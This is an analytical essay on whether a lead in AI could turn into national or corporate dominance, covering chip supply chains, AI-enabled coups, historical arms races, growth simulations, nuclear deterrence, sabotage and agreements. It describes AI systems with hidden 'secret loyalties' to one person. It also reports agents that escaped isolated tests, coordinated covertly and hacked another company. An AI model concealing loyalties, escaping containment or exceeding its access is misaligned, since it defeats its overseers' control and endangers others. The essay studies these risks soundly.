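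These figures matter most in an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, where the gains would go mainly to the owners of chips and algorithms. Forethought expects such an explosion to begin in the United States, where most AI compute is, and thinks a single company could end up with most of the power if the explosion went far enough. Foreign chip makers would have little leverage, because refusing to sell new chips would not affect those already running.

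Companies such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands would have more leverage if AI also had to improve the chips. Their specialists have much of the know-how that AI companies would need for this research, which they learned from older colleagues and mostly never wrote down. An AI company can't easily train its systems on that knowledge without the specialists' cooperation.

The gains might not reach these countries at the same time. A factory can often start printing a new chip design right away, whereas a better chip-printing machine takes a long time to build and install. American designers such as Nvidia might therefore gain influence before the machine makers do. For a while, an explosion in chip technology could be almost as concentrated in the US as one in software.

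If progress also required many more factories, power would spread to whoever could supply minerals, construction and energy. Forethought thinks countries such as China and Saudi Arabia would do well, because they can expand industry quickly and have permissive regulations. It also thinks authoritarian countries might generally have an advantage over democracies in this scenario.

The importance of China's strengths outside AI research seems to depend on which kind of intelligence explosion occurs. Heffernan notes that China leads in installing industrial robots and is catching up fastest in AI models and in electricity for data centres. Qian argues that many supposed Chinese advantages matter little for building the most advanced models, and that Americans who worry about them confuse resources with useful capabilities. That seems right for a software explosion lasting months, but robots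 and electricity could matter more than a six-month lead in models if the explosion depended on years of factory building.

### Concentration inside the leader

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials, who might refuse to take part in a coup, with AI systems that obey only one person.

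The group might not need formal authority. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also describe secret loyalties, in which someone at an AI company trains a system to behave normally but serve that person when it matters. An army that adopted the system would be arming a hidden faction. Automated research makes secret loyalties easier to spread and hide, because each system helps to build the next and could pass the loyalty on, while fewer human researchers are there to notice.

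Their third concern is exclusive access: a few executives or officials might keep the best system for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack opponents or design weapons. At ten times the normal pace of progress, three months of secret access would put them hundreds of times ahead of everyone else, including their own colleagues, in effective compute.

Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI systems that are both very capable and reliably obedient. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's tests in July 2026 were not obedient. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. Someone planning a coup with such agents could not be sure whose orders the systems would follow. A company controlled by one person would also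 need to overcome or win over the armed forces.

Sharing access more widely would make a takeover harder, because opponents would have comparable AI to defend themselves. Forethought recommends spreading data centres and chip supply chains across democratic countries, and ensuring that many parties can use the most advanced AI. Publishing the models would be the simplest way to provide that access, but AISI points out that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards and that its developer can never withdraw the copies. Giving several governments, companies and public bodies controlled access would avoid much of that danger, though somebody would have to choose who got access.

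A close race between companies offers some protection too, since a rival with equally good AI could help resist a takeover. But it would first have to know something was wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, companies use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, and they could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

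## Whether a capability gap becomes power: historical cases and strategic models

A project could have far better AI than its rivals and still face their armies, factories and nuclear weapons. It would also have to act quickly, because its advantage might last only months. States have rarely turned large technological leads into control over their strongest rivals.

### Races between states

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of six military and space technologies, with the year in which each country first had them. These are the dates for the two leading countries in five of those technologies.

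| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 23 days |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | about 5 years |

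The lags depend on what counts as catching up. The Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1953 got most of its energy from fission, and the Soviets did not test one that used the American two-stage principle until November 1955. If catching up means matching that design, the lag was three years. Similarly, the first American astronaut's flight lasted 15 minutes and did not reach orbit, so the lag in human spaceflight depends on whether a suborbital flight counts.

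Leads of a few months to a few years therefore seem normal when two governments badly want the same technology. A lead as long as the one with the atomic bomb would outlast the intelligence explosions in the earlier examples, while a 23-day lead at ten times the normal speed of progress would be a gap of only about 4x. But all five races belong to one rivalry, so they are closer to one case than five. They also lacked a feedback loop. A satellite can't design a better satellite, so being first gave the leader little extra speed.

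### Four years with the only bomb

The closest precedent for a decisive lead is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted from July 1945 until August 1949. The United States didn't use it to disarm the Soviet Union, or even to stop the Soviet bomb programme. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

One reason is that the United States had very few bombs, with about 9 in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Specialists had to assemble each one by hand before use, and bombers would have had to carry it deep into Soviet territory. The Soviet army could probably have overrun much of western Europe. Some Americans argued for a preventive war, but President Truman rejected the idea.

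American officials also misjudged how long they had. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Spies in the Manhattan Project had passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. A government that had planned to act in the last year of its lead would have waited until after the lead had ended.

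A lead in AI might be broader than a lead in one weapon. The same systems could work on hacking, intelligence, weapons and production. They might also offer ways to disable an enemy without killing millions of people, and a government would find such an attack easier to order. But a rival might not believe in an AI advantage it had never seen in action, and then threats would fail. After Hiroshima, nobody doubted what an atomic bomb could do.

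### Industrial leads and small armies

Sytsma cites Britain in machinery and America in semiconductors as countries whose commanding leads eroded through diffusion, imitation and diminishing returns. Britain tried to protect its lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But in 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill and memorized the designs, sailed to America and soon had a mill running there. Britain's share of world manufacturing peaked at a little under a quarter around 1880, and by 1900 the United States was manufacturing more than Britain.

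While it lasted, Britain's industrial lead gave it a great deal of power over countries that hadn't industrialised. In the First Opium War (1839–42), a small expedition with steam gunboats defeated China, which had about a third of the world's people. But Britain could never dictate to France, Germany or the United States, all of which could copy its machines.

A better design can even wipe out part of the leader's own advantage. HMS Dreadnought, which Britain launched in 1906, outclassed every other battleship in the world, including the dozens Britain already had. Germany completed its first ship of the same type three years later. After that, the race depended on who could build more, and Britain stayed ahead because it had more shipyards. An AI company whose secrets leaked might likewise have to rely on its chips to stay ahead.

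Small forces have sometimes conquered large states. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as quoted by Amadori and colleagues, likens a nation with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro's 168 men captured the Inca emperor, whose army was camped nearby.

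Steel, guns and horses only partly explain the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He returned with tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had swept through the city. Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. People also remember the successful expeditions more than failures such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, of whom four survived.

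An AI system good at persuasion might recruit allies and exploit divisions much as Cortés did. But the Aztecs had never heard of Spain, whereas today's powers watch each other's AI companies closely, and several of them have nuclear weapons.

### A simulation of leads that compound

Sytsma uses a simulation to study when an economic lead would grow instead of eroding. It tracks the gaps between a leading bloc and a following bloc over 20 years in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and their hardware. In the model, better AI spreads further, wider use produces data that improve the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

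Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, and with plenty of hardware on both sides, the model comes down to two equations:

change in quality gap = b × usage gap − f × quality gap

change in usage gap = c × quality gap − d × usage gap

The gaps in quality and use between leader and follower are measured in logarithms, so equal steps stand for equal ratios. In the model, b is how much use improves quality, and c is how much quality increases use. The follower's imitation shrinks the quality gap at rate f and the use gap at rate d. The lead compounds if b × c is greater than f × d. In one of Sytsma's examples, b and c are both 0.9 while f and d are both 0.2, so the lead grows because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. In another, b is 0.05, c is 0.1 and both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.25, so the lead disappears. If f is negative, the quality gap widens by itself, which is how Sytsma represents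 an intelligence explosion.

When hardware is scarce, the result depends on how much of its income the leader reinvests in hardware. The lead compounds if b × m is greater than f × (h − m), where h is the rate at which the hardware gap fades and m is the strength of reinvestment. Sytsma's range for m corresponds to spending between 0.3 and 10 percent of national income on AI infrastructure. If b is 0.9 and both gaps fade at 0.2, the lead compounds when this spending exceeds about 3.6 percent. The $764 billion that Goldman Sachs expected five American companies to spend in 2026 is roughly 2.5 percent of American output. That is fairly close to the threshold, but nobody has measured b, and 0.9 is near the top of Sytsma's range.

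Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations of values. A run counted as extreme dominance if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. This happened in 39 percent of runs when the leader had a three-month head start and investment responded slowly, and in 62 percent when the head start was two years and investment responded quickly. About a fifth of all runs ended in convergence. In the remaining runs the gap was growing, but on average the leader was only about 30 percent richer after 20 years.

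These percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. The rate at which the quality gap changes by itself was equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had an intelligence explosion from the start. Roughly 78 percent of those runs reached the hundredfold gap. Only about 5 percent of the runs without an explosion reached it, nearly all of them through reinvestment in hardware. Someone who thinks an explosion is unlikely should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap much closer to 5 percent than to 50.

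The top of the range is also largely guesswork. Sytsma assumes, for instance, that a quarter of the leader's extra software speed remains as a lasting gap after rivals imitate it. The modeled explosions are slower than those in earlier sections, so their timings don't apply to an explosion that is over in a year. Even at the maximum rate, a twofold quality gap would take about 17 months to become fourfold, ignoring the other feedbacks. Sytsma's leader typically took about 10 years to reach the hundredfold income gap with an explosion and 14.5 years without one, though the fastest runs took three.

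The simulation is more useful for comparing a follower's possible responses. Sytsma took the runs that ended in extreme dominance and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips and supply chains and slows its research. Another, "ecosystem containment", keeps the leader's products out of other markets.

| Response at a fivefold gap | Explosion runs averted | Other runs averted |
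|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Denial works much better against a lead that depends on hardware, because it targets the source of the advantage. Against an explosion, even strong denial usually only delays the hundredfold gap, by an average of 1.3 years. Starting denial well before the gap reaches fivefold raises its success rate to about 25 percent. The figures for runs without an explosion are less certain, because only about 80 of them reached extreme dominance.

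In the real world, the follower may not have these tools. The United States can restrict China's access to advanced chips because it and its allies control the supply, so it would be in a much better position to deny resources to the leader if it fell behind. If China were behind, it would have to rely on other levers, such as the rare earth metals it refines for most of the world.

Sytsma does not claim that economic dominance would let the leader coerce anyone. If the leader's economy were a hundred times the size of the follower's, spending a tenth of its income on hardware would mean spending ten times the follower's entire annual output. But America has not been able to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, even with an economy roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's.

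### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, considers how a country might win without attacking anyone. If growth kept accelerating for long enough after AI matched human abilities, the leading country might produce more than 99 percent of the world's output without breaking any international norms. Forethought published the idea as "speculative and tentative".

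Suppose one country starts with a quarter of world output. Its economy doubles in four years, then in two, then in one, and so on. Everyone else follows the same path a year later. After nearly eight years, the leader's economy has doubled 12 times and the rest of the world's three times, so the leader has 99.4 percent of output. If every doubling took four years, the same one-year lead would raise its share only from 25 to about 28 percent.

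But three months before the end, the leader in this example has only about 62 percent. The rest of its share comes from the final doublings, the last of which takes 17 hours, and no economy of mines and factories could double that fast. If the doubling time can't fall below three months, a one-year lead allows at most four doublings, and the leader's share stops at 84 percent. With a minimum of one year, it stops at 40 percent. Reaching 99 percent with a one-year lead would require an economy that doubles about every six weeks.

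Robots would have to do most of this work. In an industrial explosion, AI systems and robots build the factories that make more robots, so output no longer depends on the number of human workers. A short lead gives a much smaller advantage here than in software. If robot numbers double every year, a country four months ahead has only 1.26 times as many robots as its rival. To keep a large advantage, a software leader would need to enter this stage with much better robots or with control over something its rivals needed.

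The leader would also have to keep its advantage to itself. Forethought argues that a country could outgrow the world only if it was trying hard to do so. Presumably it would have to withhold its best technology from customers who would pay a lot for it. One LessWrong reader, discussing *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought secrecy would become easier deep into an intelligence explosion, because if only AI systems knew the important secrets, spies would have no human employees to recruit. The reader thought even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

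Forethought doesn't consider whether other countries would intervene militarily, so its analysis describes what the leader could do if they didn't. That is a large assumption, because a country building factories at this rate can't hide them from satellites.

### From better AI to usable force

Amadori and colleagues list the military advances that people who expect dominance have in mind, including new weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, swarms of drones, defences against nuclear missiles, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. AI can supply designs, plans and control for each of these, but something also has to happen in the physical world.

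Hacking is the fastest route because it needs no new factories. But the attacker needs a way in, and armed forces keep many of their most important systems off the internet. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, reached computers at an Iranian uranium plant that had no internet connection, probably on portable drives. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of the plant's total, and Iran soon replaced them. Much better AI might find more ways in and do more damage, but engineers would start repairs, and soldiers whose networks had failed would still have their weapons. A cyberattack is therefore more likely to give the leader a brief opening than lasting control, and the leader would need other forces to exploit that opening.

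Drones need motors, batteries, explosives and factories. Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, imagines billions of drones. Ukraine made about two million in 2024. A country starting from that level would need nine doublings to make a billion a year, which would take nine years if output doubled annually and a little over two years if it doubled every three months.

A biological weapon needs much less industry, but an attacker still has to make it in a laboratory, test it and spread it. It is also hard to aim, so the attacker would need to protect its own population first, and stockpiling vaccine for a whole country would be hard to keep secret. If the attack worked, it would kill people without giving the attacker control of the survivors.

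A state that already had missiles, satellites and shipyards could immediately use AI to improve its planning and targeting, but a company with the same AI would have no weapons to aim.

### Would nuclear deterrence hold?

Aschenbrenner claims that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". For this to be true, the leader would have to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before launch, stop them in flight, or prevent anyone from giving the order to launch.

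Missile defence alone would have to be almost perfect. China has about 600 warheads. If it launched them all and a defence had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, about six would get through. At 99.9 percent, there is still a 45 percent chance that at least one would get through. To be 90 percent sure of stopping them all, the defence would need a success rate of about 99.98 percent, even assuming that one failure didn't make others more likely.

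A first strike would leave fewer warheads for the defence to stop. If it destroyed 95 percent of them, 30 would be left, and a defence that was 99 percent reliable against each warhead would have a 74 percent chance of stopping them all. The claim is therefore less far-fetched than the figures for missile defence alone suggest. But a leader would still be accepting about a one in four chance of losing at least one city, and would be relying on two systems it had never used against a real enemy.

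Finding the weapons is the hard part. Missile submarines hide under seawater, which blocks light and nearly all radio waves, so hunters rely mostly on sound. Britain has kept at least one such submarine on patrol since 1969. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that some analysts nevertheless expect AI to track submarines and mobile launchers. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Decoys are cheap, and a worried state can build more warheads and move them more often.

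In June 2025, Ukraine showed how vulnerable part of a nuclear force can be. It smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia in trucks and used them to hit strategic bombers at several air bases, one of them in Siberia. The attack did not touch Russia's submarines or missile silos, so Russia could still have destroyed any enemy.

A state that feared losing its weapons might also make them easier to fire. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching missiles even if a first strike killed the leadership, and suggest that similar automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. It would make deterrence harder to break but would also make an accidental launch more likely. This danger could arise even if the leading state never came close to being able to disarm its rivals, because they would be acting on what they feared it could do.

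Some writers think this analysis underrates superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That comparison is a good reason not to call deterrence permanent, but it doesn't show when or how deterrence would fail. In Aschenbrenner's account of missile defence, robot factories make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and those factories would have to be built first. So unless hacking alone could disable a nuclear force, deterrence would probably outlast the first months of a software explosion, which may be all the time the leader has before its rivals catch up.

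### Sabotage

Rivals might act before a capability gap becomes power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and escalating as far as missile strikes on its data centres. If every leading state expected this, none would have much to gain by trying.

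It is unclear how much sabotage would achieve. In the standard growth model with λ at 0.5, destroying half of the leader's chips would slow its research by only 29 percent, and a rival would have to destroy three-quarters of them to halve its speed. The attack would do more damage if experiments are the main bottleneck, since losing half the chips might then halve progress. Either way, the leader would keep its algorithms and could store copies of its models in many places. A rival might do better to secretly corrupt a training run, so that the leader wasted months on a faulty system.

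Deterrence also requires each side to see what the other is doing. Radar and satellites can detect a missile launch within minutes, but an intelligence explosion could begin with no visible change to the buildings that house it. If a rival took three months to notice and decide, a leader with a four-month lead would have opened most of its gap by then. A rival that attacked at the first suspicion might bomb an ordinary training run. Nobody has agreed on what kind of AI project would justify an attack, so a state could cross its rival's red line without knowing it existed.

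Rendall and colleagues cite several critics of the proposal. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney think mutual sabotage probably won't work, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets out changes it would need before it could deter anyone. The threat of sabotage still has some force even if success is uncertain, because data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide, and a government might hesitate to bet everything on a project that a rival could hit with a few dozen missiles.

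### Coalitions and preventive war

The followers could also join forces. In the standard model with λ at 0.5, five equally large projects that pooled their chips would progress about 2.2 times as fast as one. In the earlier example, progress runs at ten orders of magnitude a year and has room for six. If each of the five were as large as the leader, they could start four months late and still reach the limit at about the same time as the leader, seven months after the leader started.

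They would need to have combined beforehand, with shared methods and compatible chips, and to trust each other with their secrets. Coalitions between states usually take longer. European powers formed seven of them against France between 1792 and 1815 before they defeated it for good. Second-ranked powers often prefer to bargain with the strongest one, and a leader could offer one coalition member a share of its technology to leave.

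A trailing state might decide to fight before it was too late. It can't be sure that a stronger rival will keep its promises, so even a risky war now may look better than being weak later. Rendall and colleagues note that states have fought preventive wars for this reason, but they give several reasons to doubt that this would happen with AI. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. And since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

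The record of attacks on nuclear programmes supports them. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. In 1963, the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's programme and sounded out the Soviet Union about it, but China tested its first bomb a year later.

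Rendall and colleagues still think a nuclear power might take the risk if it could see that its rival's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion. The United States accepted a real chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, over a much smaller shift in power. A war could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Because nobody can count AI capability like missiles, both sides might believe they would win.

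### Agreements

The three risks in Rendall and colleagues' title are that a rival overtakes you, that the race leads to war, and that the AI escapes everyone's control. A leader that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from having been first, and its rivals would be in danger too. Racing makes loss of control more likely, since developers have less time to test their systems and more reason to accept risks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that officials might tolerate even a double-digit chance of losing control if they thought falling behind was the only alternative.

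Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, and they worry that American talk of a race could start one. Their evidence comes mostly from China's public statements and actions, which would look the same, at least for a while, if China had a secret programme. But if China isn't racing yet, an American crash programme would give it a strong reason to begin.

Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States should offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and offer a share of the benefits, and China would accept limits on its own AI. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes China would let the United States get that far without attacking. China would also have to trust a promise that nobody could enforce once the American lead was decisive. An earlier deal would be easier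 to trust, because each side could still threaten the other.

An agreement to limit AI would need a way to check compliance. Inspectors can find large data centres, but they can't easily detect better algorithms. If better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, then after five years a system built under a fixed compute cap could match one built with 243 times as much compute and the original algorithms. A cap would also slow algorithmic progress if much of it depends on scale, as Gundlach's team found. At the 1.5-fold annual rate for small models, the five-year gain would be less than eightfold. A cap would therefore hold back AI for longer than the threefold rate suggests, though Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

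Another option is to put the most advanced AI research under an international monopoly, as the United States proposed for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. That plan failed largely because the United States wanted inspections in place before it gave up its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. A country with the best AI would face the same choice about when to hand over its models, and each month of negotiation during an intelligence explosion could make it more tempted to keep its lead.

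Rendall and colleagues have more hope for cooperation on safety, because no state benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Governments could share methods for controlling AI in the same way, even if they agreed on little else. But these methods would be harder to share, because a method that makes an AI system more obedient may also make it a better researcher or weapon.
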